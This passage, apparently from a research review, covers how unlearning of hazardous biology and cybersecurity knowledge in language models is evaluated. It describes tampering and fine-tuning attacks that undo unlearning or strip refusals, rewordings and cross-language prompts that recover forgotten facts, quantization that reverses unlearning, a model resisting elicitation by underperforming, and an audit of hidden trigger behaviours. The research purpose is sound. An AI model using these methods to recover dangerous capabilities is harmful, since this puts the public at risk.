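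Light filtering may not produce such a model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report that OpenAI roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related datasets when it pretrained gpt-oss, its open-weight model. After they trained both models not to refuse, gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. The models that were pretrained on filtered text and resisted 10,000 steps of malicious fine-tuning would make better controls, but they are much smaller than the models that most concern developers.

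An easier option is to test the same model on different facts, as Deeb and Roger did when they tested Llama on birthdays it had never seen. This control accounts for what the model gains from learning the question format and from the search for the best checkpoint, but not for how well a model could guess real facts about viruses from its other knowledge of biology. The control score is therefore probably too low, and the recoverable share too high.

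### The model tampering benchmark

The broadest comparison of attacks on unlearned models comes from Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight methods to unlearn hazardous biology from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight checkpoints for each method. Adding one model released by the TAR researchers gave them 65, and they tried eleven attacks on each. Five attacks changed only the prompt. The other six tampered with the model: two perturbed its activations, one pruned its weights, and three fine-tuned it, including one that used only Wikipedia text.

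The table gives results for the best checkpoint of each method, chosen for low WMDP scores and little loss of general ability before any attack. The writing score is one tenth of the score on MT-Bench, which grades long answers. The last column gives the recoverable share, calculated from the tampering scores. Che and colleagues don't report a control model that never learned the biology, so the calculation uses 25%, the score from guessing, in its place.

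| Model | WMDP biology | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Writing score | Recoverable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.78 | – |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.13 | 91% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.68 | 70% |
| RMU with perturbed activations | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.71 | 85% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.71 | 87% |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.76 | 100% |
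| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.76 | 89% |
| PullBack & proJect | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.78 | 85% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.12 | 24% |

Before the attacks, the models unlearned with representation rerouting and Erasure of Language Memory looked close to ideal, scoring near chance on WMDP and losing almost no writing ability. After tampering, the rerouted model scored 66% and the Erasure of Language Memory model matched the original model. An evaluator who tried only the prompt attacks on the rerouted model would have seen its score rise by 2 points, whereas tampering raised it by 40.

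Fine-tuning quickly undid the unlearning. Every fine-tuning attack used at most 16 steps and 128 examples, and the strongest attack reversed more than 30 points of apparent forgetting for every method that preserved general ability. Even one step on a batch of 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. Some of these attacks used papers from the forget set, which might contain answers to the test questions, but the attacks seem to have mainly uncovered existing knowledge. A single step is very little time to learn a subject, and even the strongest tampering attack raised the original model's score by only a point.

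TAR was the exception, since only one of nine fine-tuning attacks raised its score by more than 10 points. But it had lost most of its ability to write fluently. Its MMLU score fell only from 64% to 54%, so a disruption limit based on multiple-choice questions would have understated the damage. TAR's recoverable share is also the most sensitive to the missing control. If a control had scored 35% after the same attacks, TAR's share would be 3% instead of 24%, while the share for representation rerouting would fall only from 89% to 86%.

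Che and colleagues also propose that evaluators use fine-tuning even when attackers can only send prompts. Evaluators can't try every prompt, so the team tested whether fine-tuning gives a cautious estimate of what an unseen prompt attack might achieve. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of LoRA and full fine-tuning recovered at least as much as the best of the five prompt attacks. The UK AI Security Institute then tried a private attack, which most of the research team could not see, and fine-tuning did at least as well on 60 of the 65 models.

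An evaluator can therefore treat the score after fine-tuning as a rough upper limit on what prompts will recover. The five exceptions show that this limit can be too low, and all 65 models came from the same Llama model. The limit may also be far too high for a service where users can send only text. The rerouted model regained 40 points through tampering but only 2 through the best prompts, and a developer who keeps the weights private might reasonably care more about the prompting result.

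### What developers test before releasing weights

Nobody can take back a model's weights once they are published, yet developers have often tested only the version they release. Wallace and colleagues note that developers of recent open-weight models estimated possible harm from how often the model refused unsafe requests, although determined attackers can train the model to stop refusing. Che and colleagues point out that Meta's reported safety testing of Llama 2 and Llama 3 did not include tampering.

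OpenAI ran a more demanding test before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI simulated an attacker who had strong technical skills and millions of dollars for computing, but who could not train such a model from scratch. They fine-tuned the larger version, gpt-oss-120b, to be as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, using the reinforcement learning system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

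They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly zero without harming its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist data, including questions from WMDP and laboratory protocols with deliberate errors for it to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it on hacking competition challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test.

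A test of the released version can be misleading. On one set of long-answer biology questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, but after fine-tuning it scored above the human experts' baseline. It still did worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Overall, the fine-tuned models did worse than o3, an OpenAI model available only through the company's own services. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold in both fields. In biology, a model reaches that threshold if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

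Both the study and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) also compare gpt-oss with other open-weight models. On most of the biology evaluations, at least one of those models scored as high as gpt-oss or nearly so. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models, so they probably underestimated them and overestimated how much gpt-oss added. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach High capability, and the company released the weights.

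Unlike a relearning test, this test measured how dangerous the model could become. Training on WMDP questions would ruin a test of unlearning, but for a decision about release it doesn't matter whether an attacker uncovers a hidden capability or teaches the model a new one, since the harm is the same. A developer who uses unlearning before a release would need a relearning test to see whether the unlearning removed anything, and worst-case fine-tuning to see whether the remaining danger is acceptable.

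Outside organizations have also begun to test open-weight models before their release. In July 2026, the British and American government institutes that evaluate AI models assessed the hacking abilities of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot whose weights were due to be released later that month (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026).

Moonshot tried to limit those abilities in its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, by changing the training data. During development, it found that the model's skill at exploiting software flaws rose steadily with further training. Maier (2026) recounts in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both from the training of the version whose weights it would publish in November 2026, but kept the general coding tasks.

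Moonshot then compared the two versions on its own test, which asks a model to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software. The version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The earlier Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The released model kept about 83% of the improvement over its predecessor, even though Moonshot had removed the data it thought was responsible for it. General coding skill apparently supplies much of what a model needs to exploit software, so a skill like this would also be hard to unlearn.

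Few developers publish a comparison of a model with and without a safety measure, and this one is useful. But both scores are for the models as Moonshot trained them. An attacker could fine-tune the released weights on the kind of security data that Moonshot removed, which might close the 9.5-point gap within a few training steps. Fine-tuning both versions in the same way and comparing their scores afterwards would show how much protection removing the data provides.

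Moonshot defends the release by comparing the model with others. According to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model As Fears Grow* (2026), it aims not to publish weights that would raise the overall limit of AI hacking ability, and it argues that open models help more organisations secure their own software. By its own count, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7% on the same test. OpenAI also took into account what other models could already do. This comparison is a sensible way to estimate the extra harm from one release, but each release raises the level against which developers judge the next. A series of releases could therefore add up to a large increase in danger even if each one met this standard.

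## What do prompting tests and internal inspection add?

Relearning tests change the weights, which leaves some doubt about whether fine-tuning uncovered an answer or taught it. An evaluator can largely avoid that doubt by leaving the weights unchanged and rewording the questions, comparing the probabilities the model gives to different answers, or examining its activations. If one of these tests finds an answer the model could not have guessed, unlearning has failed for that fact, but if they find nothing, the knowledge may still be in the weights.

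### Asking in other words

Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, measured how much unlearned information rewording a prompt can recover. The team, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, used TOFU, a benchmark of 200 fictional authors with 20 questions about each. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on all 4,000 questions and answers, then used six methods to make it forget some of the fictional authors.

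TOFU usually measures success by forget quality, which compares the unlearned model with a model trained only on the authors to be retained. For each question about a forgotten author, the benchmark calculates the ratio of the probability each model assigns to some wrong answers to the probability it assigns to a reworded right one. Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test comparing the two models' ratios, so a value near 1 means the test gave no evidence of a difference. When only two authors are to be forgotten, there are just 40 questions, so the test could easily miss a modest difference.

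Two of the six methods leave the weights unchanged. One adds trained vectors before the question, and the other adds a few worked examples that include a wrong answer. Their forget quality was 0.27 and 0.41 when the model had to forget two authors, but below 0.01 for both when it had to forget twenty. Some of that drop may be due to sample size, since 400 questions can expose a mismatch that 40 would not. Gupta and colleagues left both methods out of the next stage.

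In that stage, a second model rewrote each of the 40 questions in eight styles, such as role play, an appeal to authority or a hypothetical scenario. When an attempt failed, the second model tried again with new wording. A third model scored each response from 0 to 1 for how much of the right answer it contained. The attack success rate is the share of responses that scored above 0.2.

| Model | Forget quality | Attack success rate |
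|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 87.5% |
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |

The SimNPO model was almost indistinguishable, as measured by forget quality, from a model that had never learned about the two authors, but the attacks succeeded on it only 12.8 percentage points less often than on the model with no unlearning.

Elaborate prompts may not explain much of the success, since the plainest of the eight styles, which just asks for a full factual answer, succeeded 77.5–82.5% of the time. The contrast with forget quality may arise mostly because that metric compares probabilities and doesn't check what the model writes. Multiple-choice prompts did worst, at 45–70%, so a multiple-choice test like WMDP may miss knowledge that other prompts can elicit.

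The success rates should be discounted somewhat. A person who checked ten responses without seeing the judge's scores agreed with its verdict on seven. In one of the disagreements, the judge gave 0.739 to a response in which the SimNPO model made up the professions of an author's parents, calling them an architect and a journalist when they were a florist and a game developer. Retrying failed attacks gives a judge like this more chances to make such a mistake.

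The model can also guess some answers. Gupta and colleagues illustrate recovery with a response that correctly gives Kuwait City as the birthplace of the author Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, but his name suggests that answer. They do not report the success rate for a model never trained on these authors, so the recoverable share is uncertain. If that control scored zero, the share would be 83% for NPO and 96% for RMU. If it scored 50%, the shares would be 61% and 91%.

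Guessing cannot explain all of the leakage, though. The NPO model reproduced, word for word, a long sentence about how one author's parents had influenced his writing. The AltPO model correctly named the prize that another author had won. Easily guessed questions would also tend to leak under every method, but the correlation between any two methods' leakage scores was never above 0.29.

Translating the questions into seven languages, without the other tricks, produced a measured leak in only 33 of 1,116 responses, or 2.95%. In this test, a response counted as a leak if it shared enough words with the reference answer, so this figure is not comparable with the judge's. German had the highest rate, at 10%, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. If the models replied in the language of the question and the reference answers were in English, this scoring would have missed most correct replies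 in those three languages.

It is unclear how far the high recovery on TOFU carries over to dangerous knowledge. Deeb and Roger found that facts inserted by fine-tuning can be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, which makes the TOFU result more worrying. But the TOFU model had memorised a fixed answer to each test question, so one successful prompt could recover the whole answer. Knowledge of virology comes from many documents and has no single stored answer.

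### Examples in the prompt and repeated attempts

An evaluator can also put related facts before the question instead of disguising it. *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026) tests seven unlearning methods on 40 TOFU questions, first giving the model two other questions about the same author with their true answers. In a second test, the forgotten material comes up over several turns of conversation. The paper's own method, EASE, leaked least in both tests, while a single priming exchange completely undid SimNPO's unlearning.

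Including two facts about an author in a prompt may also help a model guess a third, such as the author's nationality. A model that never learned about the author should answer the same prompts, so that the evaluator can subtract the effect of such guesses. A failure with examples doesn't prove much either. When Niyigaba and colleagues tried five examples, they helped one model told to underperform and made another do worse.

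Most evaluations take one answer to each question, but language models choose their words partly at random, and an attacker can ask again. If the model answers question $i$ correctly with probability $p_i$ on each attempt, the expected share of $N$ questions that it answers at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(1-(1-p_i)^k\big)$$

The single-attempt score is not enough, because two models with the same score can differ in how many questions they are able to answer. For example, one hypothetical model has a 5% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, while another has a 50% chance on ten of them and no chance on the other 90. Both average 5% on one attempt. After 16 attempts at each question, the first model will have answered about 56 questions correctly at least once, and the second only ten.

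The attacker still has to recognise the right answer among the wrong ones. The first model gets 19 of every 20 answers wrong. This makes its laboratory instructions nearly useless to a novice, but its computer exploits are still quite useful because the attacker can run each one to see whether it works. Reinforcement learning can also reward the occasional correct answers, so the score over many attempts indicates whether that kind of training could restore the capability.

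Repeated sampling doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, because a model that guesses at random among four options has about a 99% chance of picking the right one at least once in 16 attempts.

Sometimes a prompt works for no obvious reason. *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested a range of rewordings on eight unlearning methods, using the biology part of WMDP. Putting irrelevant text in another language before the question raised the score of a model unlearned with Erasure of Language Memory from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. The added text did not have a comparable effect on any other method. An evaluator who omitted this prompt would have judged Erasure of Language Memory much more effective.

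### Asking for a letter and scoring the whole answer

To do well on the standard WMDP test, a model must have the relevant knowledge, match it to one of the options and select the corresponding letter. Unlearning can lower the score by disrupting any of these.

Jang and colleagues checked whether the format was hiding knowledge by comparing the letters that the models wrote with the letters that they rated most likely. Only 40% of the RMU model's responses were a valid letter, and about 40% of those were correct. The team gave the remaining responses the 25% expected from guessing, so the overall score was

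$$0.4\times0.40+0.6\times0.25=0.31$$

An evaluator who looked only at that total would miss the better performance on valid responses. Across the methods, though, scores based on the letters the models wrote were similar to scores based on the probabilities they assigned to each letter, and Jang and colleagues concluded that formatting was generally not hiding the models' knowledge.

Both of their measures still depend on letters. Another approach is to remove the options, give the model only the question, and compare the probabilities of the four answers written out in full. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a question $x$, a common score is the average log-probability per token:

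$$\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\log p(y_j\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{j-1})$$

Averaging matters because every extra token lowers an answer's total probability. A two-token answer with a probability of 0.3 per token has a total of 0.09, while a five-token answer with 0.5 per token has a total of only about 0.03. The first answer therefore ranks higher by total probability, even though the second has a higher average per token.

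Full-answer scoring can detect knowledge that the model would never write out, since the right answer only has to be more probable than three wrong ones. But a model without the knowledge might score above 25% if the right answers are more naturally worded. Here too, a control model that never learned the subject would show how much of the score to discount.

### Inside 23 unlearned models

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) scored full answers and examined individual neurons in publicly available models that had undergone unlearning on the cybersecurity part of WMDP. They did the work in Anthropic's Fellows programme and conclude that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it. The figures here come from a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*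 (2026).

When Shone and Dunlap asked 23 unlearned models to answer with a letter, some scored close to 25%. When they compared full answers instead, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer first on most of the questions that each had answered correctly before unlearning. That count alone does not show how much knowledge survived, because a model that did this on 55% of those questions would be counted the same as one that did it on 95%.

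The knowledge seemed to be hidden in two ways. In some models, cybersecurity text triggered a disruption in the model's internal computation, and the answer never formed properly. The methods that looked most successful on the letter test hid knowledge this way.

In models unlearned with gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO or TAR, the answer seemed to form partway through the layers, and something near the output then suppressed it. Unlearning had amplified a group of neurons that were already active on all kinds of text, making their activations 3 to 50 times as large as before, or up to hundreds of times as large with TAR.

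Shone and Dunlap then reset some of the models' neurons to their state before unlearning. In several models, resetting a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons returned some of the suppressed answers to first place. Those neurons probably did not store the answers themselves, because in a companion study that 凤凰网 also describes, erasing a single fact took between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested. More likely, they had been suppressing knowledge held elsewhere, much as Yang, Kim and colleagues proposed in *Erase or Hide?*.

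A second intervention targeted two unlearning methods, K-FADE and CUT, which shifted the model's activations in one overall direction whenever it read a cybersecurity question. Removing that direction raised the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first from 32–47% to 72–84%. If both figures refer to the same set of questions, a model below 50% would not have been among the 14. So full-answer scoring probably underestimated what these models knew, and at least some of the other nine models were hiding knowledge too.

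Interventions like this need a comparison because any edit to the activations might change the ranking of the answers. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* also removed a direction from unlearned models, and repeated the procedure with a matched control and several random directions. If random directions brought back as many answers, the recovery would not be specific to the chosen direction.

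The companion study also suggests what real removal would look like. When the researchers suppressed the neurons that recall García Márquez as the author of *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Borges instead. If a model had truly lost its hazardous knowledge, one would expect a plausible wrong answer to take first place similarly. In 14 of the 23 models, the right answer mostly kept its rank.

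The difference between the two kinds of hiding could matter to a developer who wants to try unlearning again, though nobody seems to have tested this. If the answer still forms and only the output is blocked, the weights behind it are active on the forget set, and an ordinary update may be able to change them. If hazardous text disrupts the computation before the answer forms, an update computed on that text would mostly miss those weights, and eliciting the capability first might help more.

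### Probes, audits and compression

A model can pass every check of its output while its internal representations stay the same. Representation-based verification therefore examines the model's activations on material it was meant to forget. It measures how closely they still match the original model's, or tests whether a simple classifier, called a probe, can predict the right answer from them. Evaluators train the probe on activations from questions with known answers, then test it on new questions.

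Jang and colleagues trained probes at each layer. For the model unlearned with Erasure of Language Memory, the probes became accurate when the irrelevant text preceded the question, so the prompt had changed the computation well before the output. For the RMU model, the probes recovered no meaningful information. This is weaker evidence of removal than it appears, because probes read only activations, which RMU has displaced, and the weights that would otherwise produce the answer may be intact.

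Internal inspection may be especially useful for finding tendencies, which can stay hidden until the right circumstances arise. 凤凰网 describes a blind audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 examined 58 adapters that gave a model some hidden behaviour. It correctly identified the behaviour in 40% of audits when it had access only to outputs, 61% when it could also steer the model along the directions that fine-tuning had changed most, and 75% when it could also read individual neurons.

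One of the adapted models would bring up Israeli food only when a prompt mentioned the year 2027. None of the audit's prompts did, so the behaviour never appeared in the output, but the auditor with neuron readings identified it in all three attempts. Finding a behaviour that fine-tuning added differs from finding one that survived unlearning, but the evaluator of an unlearned model usually has the original model for comparison, as the auditor did here.

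Compression is another check that needs no training. Developers often store weights at lower precision so a model can run on cheaper hardware. The LessWrong post *reversing unlearning with compression techniques* cites work by Zhang and others (not the team behind NPO) in which storing each of an unlearned model's weights in four bits brought back a substantial fraction of the forgotten knowledge.

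Four bits allow only 16 values. Suppose the values are 0.1 apart and unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34. Both round to 0.3, so compression erases the change. If the same happens to most of the weights, the compressed model is close to a compressed copy of the original. A developer who plans to release a compressed version should therefore test that version too.

### When the tests disagree with relearning

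Tests of both RMU and TAR conflict, but in opposite directions. Jang and colleagues describe both methods as robust because no rewording of the prompts recovered much from either. But when Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU model on ten harmless texts, it regained nearly all of its lost biology score. Those texts could hardly have taught it the answers, so this relearning test is more credible. The prompts and probes missed the knowledge because RMU disrupts the activations both rely on.

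With TAR, the relearning test reveals less. Che and colleagues' tampering attacks recovered little biology knowledge from the model, but Shone and Dunlap's examination of TAR on cybersecurity suggests that the answer still forms inside the model and is then blocked. The comparison is imperfect because the subjects differ, but one would expect such a conflict from a method that trains a model to withstand fine-tuning. The knowledge may remain even when the usual attack fails to restore it, and an attacker with a different approach might succeed.

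Prompting and relearning tests can also give different results when unlearning has hidden each fact separately, because the right prompts might recover individual facts that a relearning test would miss. If prompts seem to recover knowledge but the fine-tuned model does no better than the control, the evaluator should first suspect lucky guesses or lenient grading.

Feng and colleagues found that unlearning evaluation results vary significantly by task, so a prompting test that asks for written answers and a relearning test that asks for multiple-choice letters may disagree only because their formats differ. To rule this out, the evaluator can ask the model the same held-out questions in both formats, before and after fine-tuning.

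## What can elicitation miss or misread?

Elicitation misses a capability when nobody tries the subject, language, tool or training recipe that would bring it out. Wider testing reduces this risk but can't rule it out. Elicitation overstates a capability when the fine-tuning or the prompt supplies something the model lacked. Comparing the results with those of a control model corrects much of this error.

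### Capabilities outside the forget set

An adapter trained on the forget set brings out only the knowledge that set covers and closely related knowledge. If a developer's forget set covers viruses but not toxins, then the elicitation, the unlearning and the relearning test can all succeed while the model's knowledge of toxins remains unchanged.

Random sampling can leave gaps even in a subject that the developer has thought of. If a subject has $n$ equally common topics, the average number of examples needed to include every topic at least once is

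$$n\left(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\dots+\tfrac1n\right)$$

*Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to describe how a model learns a task with many parts, but the formula applies just as well to building a forget set. Covering a hundred topics would take about 519 examples, and more if some topics are rare.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a similar gap in testing. Suppose evaluators have ten dangerous tasks, train the model on five of them to remove any underperformance, and test it on the other five. If the model underperforms on only one task, and that task is one of the five test tasks, the training may never correct the underperformance.

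The best remedy is probably to have specialists who have not seen the forget set write the held-out questions, including some on neighbouring subjects. These specialists are less likely to have the same blind spots as the developer, though some may still overlap.

### Skills that nobody can demonstrate

Redwood Research points out that human demonstrations stop working as elicitation once the model can outperform the demonstrators, and that human grading fails once people can't recognise the better answer. Imitating people may even make a model worse. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as the human participants, a strategy that a human demonstration would not teach.

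People can partly compensate by taking longer. A person can spend a week writing or judging something that an agent produces in five minutes, so the problem may become serious only when models are far ahead of their testers. Reinforcement learning also lets the model find its own strategy where a computer can check the result. Wallace and colleagues used it for cybersecurity after supervised fine-tuning achieved very little in a brief trial. Laboratory biology has no such quick check, and a temporary adapter trained on text would have nothing suitable to imitate.

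A model might also resist elicitation by training, as Taylor and colleagues acknowledge.

### Other languages and other wordings

Sondej and colleagues extended the earlier comparison of the facts about Paris and Madrid to other languages. The gradient for unlearning the English sentence about Paris overlapped by about 50% with the gradients for its German and Spanish translations, but only weakly with those for the Russian and Portuguese ones. Its overlap with the gradient for the English sentence about Madrid was 84%, so by this measure the update would affect a different fact in English more than the same fact in German. The test was a single pass through a small model and involved no unlearning, but the team infers that languages with weak overlap would need separate unlearning.

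In *Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning*, Skow, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) taught models a set of facts, many of them invented, in one language and then applied unlearning in that language. They then tested the models on those facts in 173 other combinations of language and script. In the table, 100% removal means that the model gives the answers no more probability than a model that never learned the facts.

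| Method | Removal, same language | Removal, question in another language | Removal, question and answer in another language | Left in the worst language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 97.2% | 91.0% | 81.8% | 49.2% |
| Gradient difference | 99.7% | 96.4% | 110.5% | 26.2% |
| RMU | 100.2% | 91.1% | 63.5% | 75.4% |

With RMU, only 18% of the other languages reached 90% removal. Gradient difference did better, but its 110.5% removal means the model did worse on the answers than one that had never seen them, which suggests some wider damage.

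These percentages can exaggerate how much is left. Teaching had raised the average probability of the answers by 0.82 in the original language but by only 0.09 when both question and answer were in another language, so a large percentage remaining in the other language may be only a small probability. Other gaps are large even in absolute terms. After one model unlearned Hindi questions written in Roman letters, the probability of a correct answer to a question in that form fell from 0.538 to below 0.001, but for the same question in native script it fell only from 0.984 to 0.955.

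A model may also fail to state a fact in one language that it learned in another. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* reports large gains from asking a question in one language and telling the model to answer in the language in which it learned the fact. The more this helped for a pair of languages, the more unlearning in one tended to affect the other (correlation 0.50). Evaluators should therefore try asking in one language and requesting the answer in another. They should also test each pair in both directions, because *Multilingual Amnesia* (2026) finds that unlearning in French can affect English more than unlearning in English affects French.

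Unlearning in every language would take a lot of resources, and in Skow and colleagues' experiments it did more damage to other knowledge. Their method chooses a few languages that it predicts will cover the rest. On average, it left 7.8–27.3% less knowledge in the untreated languages than a uniform choice did. Testing in many languages is much less risky because it doesn't change the model. A developer can then add the languages in which knowledge remains to the forget set.

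### Tools and long tasks

WMDP asks for one letter, so it can't measure whether a model can search for missing information, correct its mistakes or divide work among several copies of itself. A small invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose an attack on a computer network takes 20 steps, and unlearning lowers the model's chance of success at each step from 95% to 90%. Its chance of completing the attack falls from

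$$0.95^{20}\approx36\%\quad\text{to}\quad0.90^{20}\approx12\%$$

If a new tool lets the unlearned model detect a failed step and retry it once, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the whole attack succeeds 82% of the time. The unlearned model with the tool is more dangerous than the original was without it.

Wallace and colleagues accounted for this by training gpt-oss with tools and testing it on five emulated networks, where it had to explore and chain several steps together. But not every addition helps. For example, having several copies of the model answer a biology question independently and taking the most common answer did not improve the scores further.

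Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, advise developers to retest a model whenever its tools or agent abilities change. This works well for a model on the developer's own servers. Once the weights are public, a later test can reveal a danger, but the developer can no longer withdraw the model.

### One recipe fails and another succeeds

TAR reportedly fails when the attacker trains a LoRA adapter. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) notes that the attacks TAR simulates come from a chosen set. An attack outside that set may therefore still work. Adding LoRA to the set might fix this failure, but other attacks would still be missing from it.

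The choice of fine-tuning recipe can also change whether an unlearning method looks durable. Łucki and colleagues raised an RMU model's biology score to 61.6% by fine-tuning it on ten harmless texts. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning Against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned another RMU model on hazardous documents, and after 125 updates it scored only 34.8%. Both models had scored about 65% before unlearning, so the second result alone would suggest that RMU is durable. The two RMU models may have differed, but the second attack was probably also too weak, with a learning rate of only 0.000004.

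Some attack settings affect the results more than others. *TamperBench* (2026) reports that trying more optimisers, the algorithms that turn gradients into weight changes, did not strengthen a LoRA attack on a model's refusals. Raising the number of harmful examples from 64 to 3,000, however, increased the best score for harmful answers from about 0.63 to 0.7.

Evaluators should also design an attack against the particular defence. Sondej and colleagues did this for RepSelect by applying its own filter to the attack, so that the attack changed the model in the same weak directions as the unlearning. For hazardous biology in Llama-3.1-8B, the average answer probability rose from 1.7% to 2.3% under this attack and to 3.3% under ordinary fine-tuning. This result is encouraging, although the people who built the defence also designed the attack.

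### When fine-tuning teaches

A high score after elicitation can overstate what was hidden, because training can also add new ability. Wallace and colleagues attribute gpt-oss's improvement in biology partly to the loss of its refusals and partly to new ability. Knowing the type of training isn't enough to tell hidden ability from new ability. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would never have produced itself, while reinforcement learning sometimes only amplifies behaviour it already had.

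This error affects the unlearning as well as the measurement. If a temporary adapter has taught the model new facts, part of the update to the underlying weights will counteract facts that only the adapter holds. That part uses up some of the disruption limit without removing anything from the original model.

Keeping the training small is one safeguard, because revealing a capability usually takes far less information than teaching it. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap. Donoway and colleagues turn the idea into a measurement, excess description length (EDL):

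$$\mathrm{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ell_i-L_{\text{final}}\big)$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on the $i$th training example just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose two models start with a loss of 2 bits per question, equivalent to guessing among four options, and finish at 0.5 bits. If the first model reaches 0.5 after a single example, its EDL is 1.5 bits. If the second improves steadily over 1,000 examples, its EDL is about 750 bits. The second model had much more to learn, even though both had the same scores before and after training.

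*Bits That Count* tests the measure on arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and other ordinary tasks. Models that already had a capability needed orders of magnitude less information to show it, in many cases a few bits from one example. Learning the answer format also lowers the loss quickly, which can blur the result, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the part of the output that contains the answer.

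They also found that an adapter starts to do worse than full fine-tuning at about 0.01–0.1 bits per trainable value when it reveals a capability, and at more than 1 bit per value when it teaches one. RepSelect's adapter has 14 million trainable values. At 1 bit each, it could absorb far more information than a few hundred short texts contain, so its small size doesn't guarantee that it only reveals capabilities the model already has.

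When a model has related knowledge, it is hard to tell whether training reveals a capability or teaches it. After the researchers taught a model multiplication in a different notation, it needed only a tenth to a hundredth as much information to learn the target task, and its learning looked like elicitation. A model that knows ordinary virology might pick up a hazardous technique from a few examples, even if it had never encountered that technique. Whether the capability was hidden then depends partly on how "hidden" is defined.

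For isolated facts, testing on unrelated held-out facts avoids most of this difficulty. When the facts are connected, evaluators can at least keep the answers out of the training text. In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, GPT-4 wrote general passages about the people, viruses and other things named in the questions, with instructions not to include the answers, and a filter was then used to remove any that slipped through. The model being tested might still infer an answer from these passages.

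For skills, the evaluator has to rely on a control, such as the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025).

### Blocking a capability before the model has it

Pre-emptive unlearning tries to stop a model from acquiring a capability it doesn't yet have. It is a hard case for relearning tests because anything the attacker gains must be new. Li, Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-2B on all but 20 of TOFU's invented authors. They applied several unlearning methods to four facts about each omitted author, then fine-tuned the models on eight other facts about each.

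Extraction strength is higher when a model needs less of an answer's opening to complete the rest. It rose from 0.112 to 0.326 for NPO and from 0.032 to 0.257 for RMU. The test used the same facts as the attack, so the models had just learned them. An evaluator who did not know the models' history could easily conclude that forgotten knowledge had come back.

The paper counts an attack as successful only if the model keeps most of its general ability, because a high score might otherwise come mainly from fitting the attacker's data. But this condition doesn't rule that out, since a model can memorise 160 new facts and keep its general ability.

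The paper's own defence, gradient-sealed unlearning (GSU), uses dormancy. It first fine-tunes a disposable copy of the model on the forbidden material to see which neurons become more active, then trains the original model to keep those neurons' inputs well below zero. The gradients there are small, as in the one-neuron example, so an attacker's training has less effect.

GSU kept a model's WMDP biology score at 34.1% after an attack, compared with 65.4% for the undefended model. The model knew the biology before GSU was applied, so the low score could mean that GSU removed the knowledge or that it made the knowledge hard to recover through training. Restoring the original model's activations, as Hong and colleagues did, would help show which happened.

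The experiments also show that a defence can fail when the attacker uses facts the defender did not. On Qwen3.5-9B, extraction strength after five epochs of attack was 91% with no defence. GSU lowered it to 45% when the defender had used the same facts as the attacker. When the defender had used different facts about the same authors, extraction strength was 93%, and no other method did noticeably better. In some of the smaller models, GSU gave more protection when the facts differed.

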